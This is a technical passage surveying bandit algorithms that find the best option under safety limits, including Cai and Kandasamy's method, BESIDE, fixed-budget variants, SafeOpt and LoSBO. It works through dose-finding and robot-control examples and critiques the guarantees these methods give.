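The algorithm doesn't know the gaps, so it has to work towards both proofs until one succeeds. It keeps a confidence interval for every average and records which arms it has shown to be safe or unsafe. For each arm it also keeps a list of the safety properties that it has not yet cleared. Within the surviving arms it maintains a *focus set*, which contains those that could still have the highest reward. After testing everything once, it repeats the following steps:

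1. If no arm survives, it reports that no arm is safe. If the focus set contains a single arm and the data have shown that arm to be safe, it names the arm and stops.
2. If the focus set contains a single arm whose safety is still unsettled, it runs one safety test on that arm.
3. Otherwise it picks two arms from the focus set. One has the highest observed average reward, and the other has the highest upper bound on reward among the rest. It tests the reward of both, and runs one safety test on each that it has not yet shown to be safe.
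4. It removes every arm that it has shown to be unsafe. It also removes every arm whose upper bound on reward is no higher than the lower bound of some arm shown to be safe. It then updates the focus set.

Each round therefore takes at most four tests, however many safety properties there are. In a safety test, the algorithm picks the uncleared property with the highest value of

ν̂ + √(2 ln M / n),

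where ν̂ is the observed average risk on that property, n is the number of times the algorithm has tested it, and M is the number of safety tests on the arm so far. This rule favours the property that is most likely to fail. If the arm is unsafe, it tends to find the failure quickly. If the arm is safe, the order matters little, because the algorithm has to clear every property anyway.

The focus set lets the algorithm avoid safety tests on arms that it will probably eliminate for low reward. If the best safe arm is in the focus set, the algorithm can ignore the safety of the arms outside it. If the best safe arm is outside the focus set, then with high probability some arm in the set has a higher reward than the best safe arm and must therefore be unsafe. Only safety tests can eliminate that arm, so the algorithm loses nothing by running them first.

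### Why low reward needs a safe comparator

In step 4, the algorithm removes an arm for low reward only by comparing it with an arm already shown to be safe. In the five-arm example, arm 2 is the best safe arm, but arm 1 is unsafe and has a higher reward. Without this condition, the algorithm could remove arm 2 for its lower reward before finding that arm 1 is unsafe. Instead, arm 2 leaves the focus set but stays among the survivors, and it returns to the focus set once the safety tests have removed arm 1.

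The comparator has to be safe, so an algorithm that put off all its safety tests could not remove any dose. The comparator doesn't have to be the best safe arm, though. In the dose example, 20 mg is the easiest dose to certify, with a difficulty of 25, but its average reward of 0.30 is lower than that of every other dose, so it can't remove any of them. The algorithm has to certify 40 mg, which has a difficulty of 100, before it can remove 20 mg for its low reward, or 120 mg if its risk has not already ruled that dose out.

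### How close the algorithm comes to the lower bound

Cai and Kandasamy's upper bound has the same structure as their lower bound, and the two agree up to constant and logarithmic factors as δ goes to zero. The main terms of the upper bound have factors of 32 and 292 where the lower bound has 2, and the upper bound counts rounds of up to four tests. The theorem therefore shows how the number of tests depends on the gaps, but gives only a loose estimate of that number.

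The agreement with the lower bound holds for every δ when there is only one safety property. With several properties, a gap remains for the arms that the algorithm removes for risk, because the lower bound counts only tests of the property with the highest risk, as if that property were known in advance. In practice, the algorithm has to search for it, and the minimum number of tests this search requires is an open question.

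### Tests on simulated problems

Cai and Kandasamy compared five methods on problems with five arms, three safety properties, normally distributed noise with variance one, and δ = 0.1. The methods were the new algorithm, the two simple plans, and two methods that test all properties together. Of these last two, TF-LUCB-C, published by Katz-Samuels and Scott in 2019, runs all four tests on each arm it selects, and the racing method runs them on every surviving arm in every round. The table gives each method's number of tests relative to the new algorithm's, averaged over 10 runs.

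| Problem | New algorithm | Safety first | Reward first | TF-LUCB-C | Racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the arm with the lowest reward is safe | 1.00 | 0.58 | 3.09 | 1.77 | 1.81 |
| All arms are safe | 1.00 | 3.13 | 0.84 | 1.98 | 4.75 |
| Mixed | 1.00 | 4.00 | 3.47 | 2.78 | 4.06 |

Each simple plan does best on the problem that suits it and badly on the others. Cai and Kandasamy describe their algorithm as only "slightly worse" than the best plan on the first two problems. That is fair for the second problem, but on the first their algorithm used about 1.7 times as many tests as the safety-first plan. It keeps testing rewards as long as the focus set has at least two arms, even though no reward test can remove an arm in that problem.

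The mixed problem contains an arm like arm 5 in the earlier example, except that it is safe. Its average risk is 0.45 on each of the three properties, so the sampling needed to prove it safe is 3 × 400 = 1,200. Its reward gap is 0.90, so the sampling needed to show that it is inferior is only about 1.2. The safety-first plan requires the larger amount.

The comparison counts each TF-LUCB-C trial of an arm as four tests. If one trial gave all four results at once, TF-LUCB-C's figures would fall to a quarter of their values, between 0.44 and 0.70. The advantage over TF-LUCB-C therefore depends on the tests having to be run separately.

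In larger simulations, Cai and Kandasamy varied the number of properties from 2 to 64, the number of arms from 4 to 64, and δ from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁹. Their algorithm needed the fewest tests in all three series.

### The arthritis data with two limits

Cai and Kandasamy used data from the same secukinumab trial as Chen and colleagues. They allowed at most half of the patients to have any adverse event and at most a quarter to have an infection. The last two columns of the table show the results of applying their cost formulas to these figures.

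| Dose | Response | Any adverse event | Infection | Cheaper proof | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 0.360 | 0.580 | 0.160 | low reward | 91 |
| 25 mg | 0.340 | 0.519 | 0.259 | low reward | 64 |
| 75 mg | 0.469 | 0.612 | 0.184 | adverse events | 80 |
| 150 mg | 0.465 | 0.465 | 0.209 | has to pass both limits | 1,411 |
| 300 mg | 0.537 | 0.610 | 0.293 | adverse events | 83 |

Only 150 mg passes both limits. Even the placebo fails, because 58% of the patients who took it had some adverse event, so including a placebo doesn't guarantee a safe arm. More than 80% of the total complexity of 1,728 comes from proving 150 mg safe, since it passes the limits by only 0.035 and 0.041.

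The new algorithm needed fewer tests than the safety-first plan, TF-LUCB-C and racing. Cai and Kandasamy left the reward-first plan out of their chart because it performed poorly. It did so because, after removing 300 mg, it has to decide whether 75 mg or 150 mg has the higher reward. Their response rates differ by only 0.004, so the sample complexity is 62,500 for each dose, compared with 80 for determining whether 75 mg is safe.

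Two features of the simulation limit how well it applies to real trials. The simulated noise has variance one, whereas a yes-or-no outcome has a variance of at most 0.25, so real observations would be at least four times as informative. The simulation also tests for response and side effects separately, whereas a patient in a trial shows both together. Separate tests are a better model of the laboratory stage, where chemists screen compounds before anyone takes them.

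### BESIDE: choosing where to measure

*Active Learning with Safety Constraints* presents BESIDE, an algorithm that applies the same principle to a linear model, in which an arm's reward and risk are both weighted sums of its features. Each measurement gives the reward and all the safety properties at once, so BESIDE chooses only where to measure. The points it can measure can differ from the arms it has to evaluate.

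BESIDE also has a slightly weaker goal. With probability at least 1 − δ, the arm it returns has a reward within ε of the best safe arm's and a risk at most ε above the threshold. A user who needs the risk to stay within the intended threshold would have to give BESIDE a threshold lower by ε.

A measurement plan gives each point x a share λₓ of the n measurements. The error in the estimated risk of an arm z is then at most about

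√( s(z)² ln(1/δ) / n ), where s(z)² = zᵀA⁻¹z and A = Σₓ λₓ xxᵀ,

apart from constants and a term for the number of arms and limits. The factor s(z)² is small if the plan puts enough measurements on the features that matter for z. When the algorithm compares the rewards of two arms z and y, s(z − y)² takes its place. Features that the two arms share cancel out of this difference, although they still matter for the risk of each arm.

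BESIDE works in phases and halves its tolerance from one phase to the next. Each phase has three steps:

1. It chooses a plan for measuring risk and takes the measurements. The error it accepts for an arm is larger if the previous phase found that arm clearly safe, clearly unsafe or clearly inferior.
2. It estimates the risk of every arm from these measurements and works out which arms it can certify as safe.
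3. It chooses a second plan, aimed at the differences in reward between each arm and a certified arm. It takes these measurements and updates the reward gaps.

The algorithm runs for log₂(20/ε) phases, rounded up, which is six for ε = 0.5. It then uses one last batch of measurements to select the final arm from the certified ones.

The paper illustrates the method with three separate arms, which match arms 2, 3 and 5 in the earlier table. The first is the best safe arm and is well below the threshold. The second has nearly the same reward but is very unsafe. The third is barely unsafe and has a much lower reward. BESIDE has to show that the first arm is safe, and it removes the second for its risk and the third for its reward. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of trials is proportional to the sum of three inverse squared gaps, one for each arm. With the values in the table, this sum is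 25 + 6 + 4 = 35. Removing the second arm for its reward, or the third for its risk, would raise that arm's term to 400.

### The two parts of BESIDE's cost

For a single safety property, BESIDE's sample requirement has two main parts. Apart from constants and logarithms, they are

safety part: the largest value of s(z)² / (Γ + G + ε)² over all arms z, and

reward part: the largest value of s(z − z*)² / (V + G + ε)² over all arms z.

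Here z* is the best safe arm, Γ is the safety gap of arm z, and V is how far z's risk exceeds the threshold, or zero if z is safe. G is the reward gap between z and the best arm that BESIDE can certify at its current tolerance, or zero if z has the higher reward. Each part uses the best plan for its purpose, and the most demanding tolerance that BESIDE works through sets the overall requirement.

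A large G reduces both parts, because an arm's risk no longer matters once the algorithm knows the arm is inferior. A safe arm's safety gap reduces only the safety part, because being well within the limit does not show that an arm is inferior.

G also depends on how far the certification has progressed. In the dose example, a tolerance of 0.20 makes 20 mg the best available comparator, and G is zero for every dose. At a tolerance of 0.10, 40 mg also qualifies, and G rises to 0.20 for 20 mg and 0.05 for 120 mg. A smaller tolerance makes inferior arms easier to remove, but it takes more measurements to reach. BESIDE lowers its tolerance gradually to avoid taking measurements for a precise certification that may be unnecessary.

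Each of BESIDE's measurements covers all the safety properties, and the number it requires depends on the number of safety limits only through a logarithm. In Cai and Kandasamy's result, the number of tests needed to prove safety is instead a sum over all properties, because each test covers only one. In the worst case, BESIDE needs no more measurements than the best methods for problems without safety limits, up to logarithmic factors.

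For individual problems, however, its upper bound does not in general match the lower bound in *Active Learning with Safety Constraints*. That lower bound assumes an algorithm that is told in advance which of the two proofs is easier for each arm. The paper conjectures that the lower bound is too low for an algorithm that has to learn this.

### Why plans for reward or risk alone are slower

A simpler algorithm might use only one kind of plan, either for reward differences or for risk, but the paper proves that either choice can make it much slower than BESIDE. The paper's first example can be restated as two recipes made from two ingredients, each of which the algorithm can measure by itself. Recipe A has 0.25 units of the first ingredient and 0.50 of the second, and recipe B has 0.75 and 0.51. All the reward comes from the first ingredient and all the risk from the second, but the algorithm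 isn't given this information. The risk threshold is 0.505, so A is safe and B is unsafe. Because B has the higher reward, only its risk can rule it out.

The best plan for estimating the reward difference divides measurements between the ingredients in proportion to how much the recipes differ in each, which is 0.50 for the first and 0.01 for the second. The second ingredient therefore gets only about 2% of the measurements. But the risk of recipe B depends on the full amount of each ingredient, and the best plan for estimating that risk gives the second about 40%. According to the formula for s(z)², the reward plan needs almost nine times as many measurements as the risk plan to show that B is unsafe. If the recipes differ by only 0.001 in the second ingredient, with the threshold again halfway between their risks, the reward plan needs about 81 times as many.

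In this example, plans based only on reward differences need on the order of 1/ε³ measurements, while BESIDE needs about 1/ε². In a second example, plans based only on risk need on the order of 1/ε^1.5, compared with about 1/ε for BESIDE. These examples prove that neither kind of plan is good enough for every problem, but they were specially built, so they don't show how often the difference matters in practice.

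### Experiments with BESIDE

In the first simulation in *Active Learning with Safety Constraints*, every arm is safe, but the second-best arm is easy to certify as safe while the best is hard. With 100 arms, BESIDE needed about half as many trials as a method that determines the safety of every arm before looking for the highest reward. Certifying the second-best arm early is especially useful here, because BESIDE can then eliminate most of the others before measuring their risks precisely. BESIDE also needed fewer trials on randomly generated linear problems, and it beat the reward-only plan on a problem like the recipe example.

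In a second set of experiments, each arm is a classifier, a program that sorts cases into two groups, and each measurement reveals the correct label for one case. The aim is to find the most accurate classifier with a limited *false discovery rate*, the share of its positive predictions that are wrong. There are far too many possible classifiers to run BESIDE itself, so the experiments use a simplified version. It adds random noise to the known labels, trains several classifiers on the results, and adjusts them to respect the limit. It then picks new cases to label, half to estimate risk and half to estimate differences in accuracy.

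On the Adult data, which show whether each of 48,842 people earns more than $50,000 a year, this method needed about half as many labels as random selection to reach a given false discovery rate. On the German Credit data, where the task is to tell good credit risks from bad ones, it also needed about half as many labels to reach a given precision (one minus the false discovery rate). Results are averaged over 5 runs for Adult and 25 for German Credit.

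These savings are useful when labels are expensive, but BESIDE's guarantees don't cover the simplified version. Random selection is also a weak baseline. The experiments show that choosing cases carefully beats choosing them at random, but they don't isolate the benefit of removing an arm for its risk or its low reward, whichever is easier to prove.

### A safe answer after unsafe trials

Both algorithms guarantee only that the final arm is safe, in BESIDE's case up to the tolerance ε. Neither limits the number of unsafe trials before then. In the five-arm example, about 91 of the minimum 291 tests are on unsafe arms. *Active Learning with Safety Constraints* states that BESIDE may measure unsafe points and leaves safety during exploration to future work. *Multi-Metric Adaptive Experimental Design Under a Fixed Budget with Validation* (Zhang, Fiez and colleagues, 2025) mistakenly lists BESIDE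 among the methods that apply safety limits during exploration.

Unsafe trials are acceptable when a test is a laboratory assay or a label for an old credit record. They are harder to accept when each trial involves a patient. *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints*, for example, tries only doses that it has already certified as safe. When unsafe trials are allowed, an arm whose risk exceeds the threshold by Γ takes about 1/Γ² tests to rule out by its risk. Each test adds Γ of excess risk, so the total is proportional to 1/Γ. Arms just above the threshold therefore add more excess risk than extremely unsafe ones, unless they are eliminated first for their low reward.

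### When the number of trials is fixed

The methods above stop once there is enough evidence, but many studies have room for only a fixed number of participants. In the *fixed-budget* version, the number of trials T is set in advance, and the goal is to minimize the probability of a wrong final choice. Several papers since the start of 2025 address this version.

The most complete theoretical result is for linear models. *Asymptotically Optimal Linear Best Feasible Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* (Bian and Tan, 2025) gives an algorithm whose error probability, measured under the posterior distribution of the weights, falls roughly as exp(−cT) for large T, and proves that no algorithm can achieve a larger c. The value of c depends on the mistake that is hardest to rule out under the best division of trials. Each trial shows both reward and risk, so for an arm that is both unsafe and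 inferior, the evidence of its risk is added to the evidence of its lower reward. The same sum appears in Chen and colleagues' lower bound for regret, and here an algorithm attains it.

*Stochastically Constrained Best Arm Identification with Thompson Sampling* (2025) proves a similar kind of optimality for an adapted form of Thompson sampling and tests it on a dose-finding problem. That method has a parameter for how often it tries the arm that currently looks best, while Bian and Tan's algorithm needs no such tuning.

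*Fixed-Budget Constrained Best Arm Identification in Grouped Bandits* (Mukherjee and Moharir, 2026) studies options with several attributes that are tested separately, such as the services of a garage. Every attribute has to reach a minimum standard, and the reward is the average over all attributes. The algorithm removes one option per round. In the experiments, it reserves 20% of the budget for attributes that currently appear to fail, and tests each one until its observed average passes the standard or the option's share of the reserve runs out. This protects the best option from being removed because of unlucky early results. But only attributes that appear to fail are retested this way, so bad options also get extra chances to pass. Separate tests of attributes close to the standard help to catch these options.

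In simulations with ten options and five attributes, the algorithm had the lowest error rate on three of four problems. On the fourth, where every option clearly met the standard, a simpler elimination method did better. Mukherjee and Moharir describe their error bound as optimal up to a constant in the exponent, but the constant is 1,200 in the lower bound and 1/32 in the upper bound for noise of unit scale. The bounds identify the same problems as hard but leave the actual error rate very uncertain.

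A fixed budget can also run out before the evidence is conclusive, leaving the final choice without a guarantee at a chosen confidence level. Zhang and colleagues address this for website experiments by adding a second stage. Their algorithm first compares many new versions of a site with the current one on several measures, such as revenue and safety, and repeatedly drops the versions with the weakest evidence of improvement. The remaining version then goes through an A/B test, which randomly assigns visitors to the old or the new site. The new version replaces the current one only if it does better on every measure.

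## Growing a set of settings believed safe: SafeOpt

Elimination methods discover that an arm is unsafe by trying it. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, which tries a new arm only after using results from similar arms to certify it as safe. The user supplies at least one safe arm as the *seed*. The certified safe set grows outwards from the seed as results come in, and the algorithm looks for the best arm inside it.

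SafeOpt predicts risk with a Gaussian process, which also gives the uncertainty of each prediction.

### Predicting risk at untried doses

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, in this case over curves of risk against dose. Its prior mean m is the best guess of the risk before any data. Its kernel k(x, x′) measures how similar two settings are, as the covariance between their risks. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

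k(x, x′) = s² exp( −(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²) ),

where s is the typical distance of the risk from m, and ℓ, the *length scale*, controls how fast the similarity fades with distance.

For the four doses from the first section, take m = 0.30, s = 0.20 and ℓ = 60 mg. The risk at 20 mg then has a correlation of 0.95 with the risk at 40 mg, 0.61 with the risk at 80 mg and 0.25 with the risk at 120 mg.

Suppose the hospital gives 20 mg to 100 patients, and 10 of them have a serious side effect. The observation is y = 0.10 at x₁ = 20 mg. An average over 100 patients has a sampling error of a few percentage points, so the calculation uses a noise standard deviation of σ = 0.04. The updated model, called the posterior, has the following mean and variance at dose x:

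mean = m + w(y − m) and variance = k(x, x) − w·k(x, x₁), where w = k(x, x₁) / (k(x₁, x₁) + σ²).

For 40 mg, k(x, x₁) is 0.04 × 0.946 = 0.0378, and w is 0.0378/0.0416 = 0.91. The predicted risk is 0.30 − 0.91 × 0.20 = 0.118, with a standard deviation of 0.075. With several observations, w becomes a list of weights, (K + σ²I)⁻¹k(x). Here K contains the kernel values between all pairs of tried settings, and k(x) contains the kernel values between x and each tried setting.

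The table shows the predictions after this first group and after a second group of 100 patients, 20 of whom have a serious side effect on 40 mg. The intervals extend two standard deviations on either side of the mean but never go below zero.

| Dose | Mean after first group | Interval | Mean after second group | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mg | 0.11 | 0.03 to 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.05 to 0.19 |
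| 40 mg | 0.12 | 0 to 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.11 to 0.25 |
| 80 mg | 0.18 | 0 to 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.08 to 0.52 |
| 120 mg | 0.25 | 0 to 0.64 | 0.34 | 0 to 0.68 |

The second group's results raise the predicted risk at 80 mg from 0.18 to 0.30, although nobody has taken that dose. The risk rose between 20 and 40 mg, and the model extends part of that rise to higher doses.

### One round of SafeOpt

The original algorithm uses a single quantity to measure both reward and safety. The aim is to make its average as high as possible, and the average must stay above a floor. Later versions model risk separately, and the steps below follow those versions so that the steps apply to the dose example.

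Besides the seed and the kernel, the user supplies a multiplier b for the width of the intervals and a *Lipschitz constant* L, the most that risk can change per unit of distance. In each round the algorithm does the following:

1. It computes an interval for each arm's risk, from b standard deviations below the mean to b above it. It keeps only the part that also lies within every earlier interval, so the bounds never get looser. Call the two ends low(x) and high(x). It treats reward in the same way.
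2. It adds an arm x′ to the certified safe set if some arm x already in the set has high(x) + L·|x − x′| ≤ α.
3. It finds the *potential maximisers*. These are the certified arms whose upper bound on reward is at least as high as every certified arm's lower bound.
4. It finds the *potential expanders*. These are the certified arms x with low(x) + L·|x − x′| ≤ α for at least one uncertified arm x′, so that a favourable result at x could certify x′.
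5. It tries the potential maximiser or expander with the widest interval.

In the dose example, let 20 mg be the seed, b = 2 and L = 0.005 per milligram, which is the true slope. For simplicity, the algorithm updates after every 100 patients instead of after each one. After the first group, the upper bound for 20 mg is 0.186. Adding 20 × 0.005 gives 0.286, which is below the threshold of 0.30, so 40 mg joins the certified set. For 80 mg the sum is 0.486, so that dose is not added.

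The next group receives 40 mg. Nobody has tried that dose yet, so its intervals are wide, and it could both be the best dose and help certify 80 mg as safe. After the group's results, the lower bound on risk at 40 mg is 0.111. Even if the true risk were that low, the upper limit on risk at 80 mg would be 0.111 + 0.20 = 0.311, so 40 mg is no longer a potential expander. 20 mg isn't one either, so the certified set stops growing.

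Suppose the response rates in the two groups equal the true average rewards. Intervals of two standard deviations either side, calculated separately for each dose, are 0.21 to 0.39 for 20 mg and 0.40 to 0.60 for 40 mg. The intervals don't overlap, so only 40 mg is still a potential maximiser. SafeOpt has found the best safe dose without any patient taking 80 or 120 mg.

SafeOpt has no step that declares an arm unsafe. At the end of the example, the interval for 80 mg runs from 0.08 to 0.52, which still includes many safe values, so an optimistic safety test would allow the dose. Even with unlimited patients on 20 and 40 mg, the interval would only narrow to 0.22 to 0.52. The algorithm leaves 80 mg out because it can't certify the dose as safe, and the run doesn't prove that the dose is unsafe. A hospital that needed such proof would have to treat patients with 80 mg or a dose close to it.

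### Safe arms that SafeOpt cannot reach

Sui and colleagues compare SafeOpt only with the best arm that it could reach. Suppose the algorithm can learn the risk of each certified arm to within ε. From an arm x with average risk ν(x), it can certify every arm x′ with

ν(x) + ε + L·|x − x′| ≤ α,

and from those arms it can certify others, until the set stops growing. No algorithm with the same precision and the same assumptions could certify anything outside this reachable set.

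Their main theorem has two parts, which hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Every trial is safe, and after enough trials the algorithm can name an arm within ε of the best reachable one. The number of trials t is large enough once

t / (βₜγₜ) ≥ C(N + 1)/ε²,

where N is the number of arms reachable with exact knowledge, C depends on the noise, βₜ is the square of the multiplier b, and γₜ measures how much t trials can reveal about the function. Halving ε therefore takes at least four times as many trials, as it does for separate arms.

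The choice of L can prevent SafeOpt from ever trying a safe arm. With the limit of 0.015 per milligram from the earlier toxicology example, even if SafeOpt knew the risk at 20 mg exactly, it could certify doses only up to 33 mg, because 0.10 + 0.015 × 13.3 is already about 0.30. It would therefore never give anyone 40 mg. Adding doses of 27 and 34 mg would let it reach 40 mg in three steps, but each step would need its own patients.

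SafeOpt can't move between separate safe regions, even with an exact L. If a controller is safe at low and high gains but unstable in between, SafeOpt stays on the side where it started, even if the best setting is on the other. Elimination can find that setting because it tries arms on both sides. Some later versions of SafeOpt for robots can look for separate safe regions because a backup controller takes over when a trial starts to go wrong. This doesn't work for drug dosing, because a hospital can't take back a dose.

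StageOpt, the SafeOpt variant in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, first only expands the certified set. Once the set has almost stopped growing, or after a fixed number of trials, StageOpt switches to finding the highest reward inside it. SafeOpt mixes the two tasks from the start.

GoOSE, which Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause published in 2019, expands the set only where this could improve the reward. An ordinary optimiser proposes an arm that might be safe. If the arm is in the certified set, GoOSE tries it. Otherwise GoOSE tries certified arms whose results could help to certify the proposed one. If there are none, the optimiser proposes another arm. This saves trials when much of the safe region has a low reward. In a drug trial, for example, GoOSE would seldom need to certify doses below the seed if higher doses looked more effective. Both variants still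 need a chain of certified arms from the seed, so neither can cross an unsafe gap.

### Tests on movie ratings and spinal cord stimulation

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with two simpler algorithms. GP-UCB tries the arm with the highest upper bound on reward and ignores safety. Safe-UCB uses the same rule but chooses only from certified arms.

The simulations used 100 random functions drawn from the Gaussian process, on a grid of 2,500 settings, and started each algorithm from 100 random safe seeds per function. SafeOpt had lower regret than Safe-UCB, which sometimes got stuck. Arms on the edge of the certified set often have a low reward, so Safe-UCB rarely tried them, even when trying them would have certified better arms. The functions matched the model's assumptions exactly, so these results only show how the algorithms perform when those assumptions hold.

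The movie experiment used the MovieLens data, in which 943 people rated 1,682 movies from 1 to 5. Sui and colleagues summarised each movie by 20 numbers learned from a training group, and set the floor at the mean of all ratings. The algorithm made 300 recommendations to each new user, from movies the user had already rated, and received the real rating after each one.

For one user, the seed was *Return of the Jedi*, which the user had rated 5. SafeOpt then recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all rated above the floor. GP-UCB's fourth recommendation, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, was rated below it. Across all users, SafeOpt and Safe-UCB very rarely made an unsafe recommendation, while GP-UCB made one much sooner. SafeOpt also explored slightly more movies than Safe-UCB.

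The medical experiment used recordings from rats with spinal cord injuries. Each arm was a placement of two electrodes, described by four numbers, and the reward was leg muscle activity after stimulation. Bad placements are often painful and can set back recovery, so the reward had to stay above a minimum level. SafeOpt again explored a large part of the reachable set with few unsafe choices, while GP-UCB soon made unsafe ones.

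However, Sui and colleagues had fitted the kernel to data from 351 earlier stimulations at 126 placements. Some of those placements may have been painful, and a first trial would have no such data. None of these tests compares SafeOpt with an elimination method, although later work has done so on simulated drug trials.

### What happens when the constants are wrong

The safety guarantee requires intervals that contain the true risk at every arm and in every round. Their width depends on the multiplier b, and the theorem of Sui and colleagues holds for

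b = √( 2B² + 300 γₜ ln³(t/δ) ).

B is an upper limit on the function's norm in the *reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (RKHS), the family of functions that belongs to a kernel. This norm is larger for functions that swing steeply or often. For t = 20, δ = 0.05 and γₜ = 1, the second term alone makes b about 254. With intervals extending about 254 standard deviations on each side, the algorithm could hardly ever certify a new arm.

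Software therefore uses a guessed value. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found values of 2, 3 and 4 in published work and knew of no implementation that used a valid bound. They infer from the 2015 paper's description that its experiments also used a guess. SafeOpt has worked well in robotics with such values, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

Newer formulas give much smaller multipliers. One from 2017 is

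b = B + R√( 2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + ln(1/δ)) ),

where R limits the size of the noise. Since b can't be less than B, a function with norm 10 needs a multiplier of at least 10, five times the common guess of 2.

Fiedler and colleagues tested that guess on 100 random functions with norm 10. They generated 10,000 data sets from each function, fitted a Gaussian process to each data set and checked whether the interval of two standard deviations contained the whole function. On average, it failed for 27% of the data sets. The failure rate had a standard deviation of 39 percentage points across functions, which suggests that the intervals were wrong almost every time for some functions and seldom for others.

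They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 such functions, with the guessed multiplier and with valid formulas based on different values of B. The last column of the table shows results for LoSBO, their proposed replacement.

| | Guess, b = 2 | B = 2.5, too low | B = 10, correct | B = 20, too high | LoSBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a violation | 3.95% | 0.86% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Same, for the worst function | 28.62% | 13.38% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
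| Runs that never started exploring | 1.93% | 3.16% | 30.40% | 68.34% | 0.02% |
| Final performance (normalised) | 88.75% | 88.76% | 82.45% | 76.69% | 90.90% |

The worst function matters most for safety, because a user has only one function and can't tell in advance whether it is a difficult one. With B = 2.5, the average violation rate is below the 1% that δ = 0.01 allows, but the rate on one function is more than 13%.

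The correct bound allows violations in up to 1% of runs. None occurred in a million runs, but in almost a third of them the algorithm never got started. Doubling B as a precaution raised this share to more than two thirds, which helps explain why engineers prefer to use a guess.

A wrong length scale can also cause violations. Suppose the hospital in the dose example had assumed ℓ = 240 mg instead of 60 mg, and had certified each dose by its own confidence interval without the slope limit, as a popular version of SafeOpt for robots does. After 100 patients on 20 mg, the upper bounds on risk would be 0.24 for 80 mg and 0.299 for 120 mg, so the algorithm would certify both doses, although their true risks are 0.40 and 0.60.

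Fiedler and colleagues deliberately made a similar mistake by setting the length scale to four times its true value. They report violations in 12.57% of all runs, and 943 violations in 10,000 runs for the worst function. At least one of these figures must be wrong, since the worst function's rate can't be lower than the average. Both are far too high for a hard constraint. Using a different type of kernel with the right length scale made little difference to performance.

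A user could avoid these problems by finding a reliable value for B, but nobody seems to know how. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* reviews the mathematical descriptions of the norm and finds none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into a value for B. Some give only lower limits, and others require exact values of the unknown function. The user can't tune B by trial and error either, because the limit on risk applies from the first trial. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) makes the same argument to control engineers.

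Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, repeated the movie experiment, counting ratings below 4 as unsafe and using a norm bound of 3. According to a summary from King's College London, where the three worked, SafeOpt missed its safety requirement here too. It had rarely made unsafe recommendations in the original 2015 test, so the result depends heavily on the floor and the constants.

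### Using only a slope limit

Fiedler and colleagues' own solution is to take the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. Their algorithm, LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization), assumes that no measurement is ever wrong by more than E. After measuring a risk y at setting x, it certifies every setting x′ with

y + E + L·|x − x′| ≤ α.

The true risk at x is at most y + E, and the risk at x′ is at most L·|x − x′| higher. So if L and E are correct, LoSBO never tries an unsafe arm, whatever the kernel. The Gaussian process is used only to choose among the certified arms, so the user can tune it freely during the run.

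In the table, LoSBO has no violations and the best final performance. The lack of violations follows from the proof, because Fiedler and colleagues could calculate a valid slope limit from the test functions themselves. The better performance is more informative, since SafeOpt also had a correct slope limit. But LoSBO lacks SafeOpt's guarantee of finding a nearly optimal reachable arm. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO explores badly on some unusual functions, although they found none in their experiments.

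The assumption about noise is realistic for a sensor with a known maximum error, but not for a side effect that either happens or doesn't. A patient without a side effect gives a measurement of 0 even if the true risk is 0.90, so E would have to be close to 1, and LoSBO could never certify a new dose. Averaging over 100 patients makes a large error very unlikely but not impossible, so E would stay almost as large.

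Researchers also disagree about whether the Lipschitz constant L is easier to find than B. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that L is usually unknown too and about as hard to estimate. Fiedler and colleagues had already argued that a slope has a clear meaning, so an engineer can judge whether a proposed limit on it is plausible. Their argument is convincing where people have experience with similar machines, but weaker for a new drug, where a sudden rise in toxicity is the risk the trial has to guard against.

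Other researchers keep the norm but estimate it from the data. *PACSBO* (2024) does this during the run, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* adds a proof that the algorithm is safe. This removes the need to guess B, but the proof holds with high probability over functions drawn from an assumed distribution, rather than for every function with a bounded norm.

SafeOpt and LoSBO check every point on a grid, which becomes impractical beyond about three dimensions. With 50 values for each of ten parameters, the grid has about 10¹⁷ points. LoS-GP-UCB, a variant of LoSBO, drops the sets of potential maximisers and expanders. Its certified set is a union of balls around the tried settings, and it searches each ball directly for the highest upper bound on reward. Fiedler and colleagues tested it on functions with up to ten dimensions. In one dimension, it did slightly worse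 than LoSBO but better than SafeOpt with the correct norm.

### A cheaper estimator

*Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Gaussian process. Its algorithm, CoLSafe, keeps SafeOpt's five steps but predicts the risk at a setting by a weighted average of nearby measurements, using the Nadaraya–Watson estimator of 1964. CoLSafe needs a slope limit L, a limit on typical noise and a bandwidth λ, the distance within which measurements count as nearby. It then guarantees, with high probability, that every trial is safe and that the final setting is close to the best reachable one.

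The error limit for each prediction has two parts. One comes from noise and shrinks as measurements accumulate. The other is Lλ, the most the risk can differ between settings a distance λ apart, and more measurements do not reduce it. A smaller bandwidth λ reduces this second part but leaves fewer measurements to average.

Baumann and colleagues compared CoLSafe with SafeOpt on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. CoLSafe's certified set had stopped growing by trial 60. SafeOpt's set grew more slowly but was larger after 400 trials. The simulation used L = 1.75 and λ = 0.5, so the permanent part of the error was 0.875, which helps explain why CoLSafe stopped earlier. In a test on a real robot arm with three parameters, CoLSafe caused no failures and improved the reward faster than SafeOpt.

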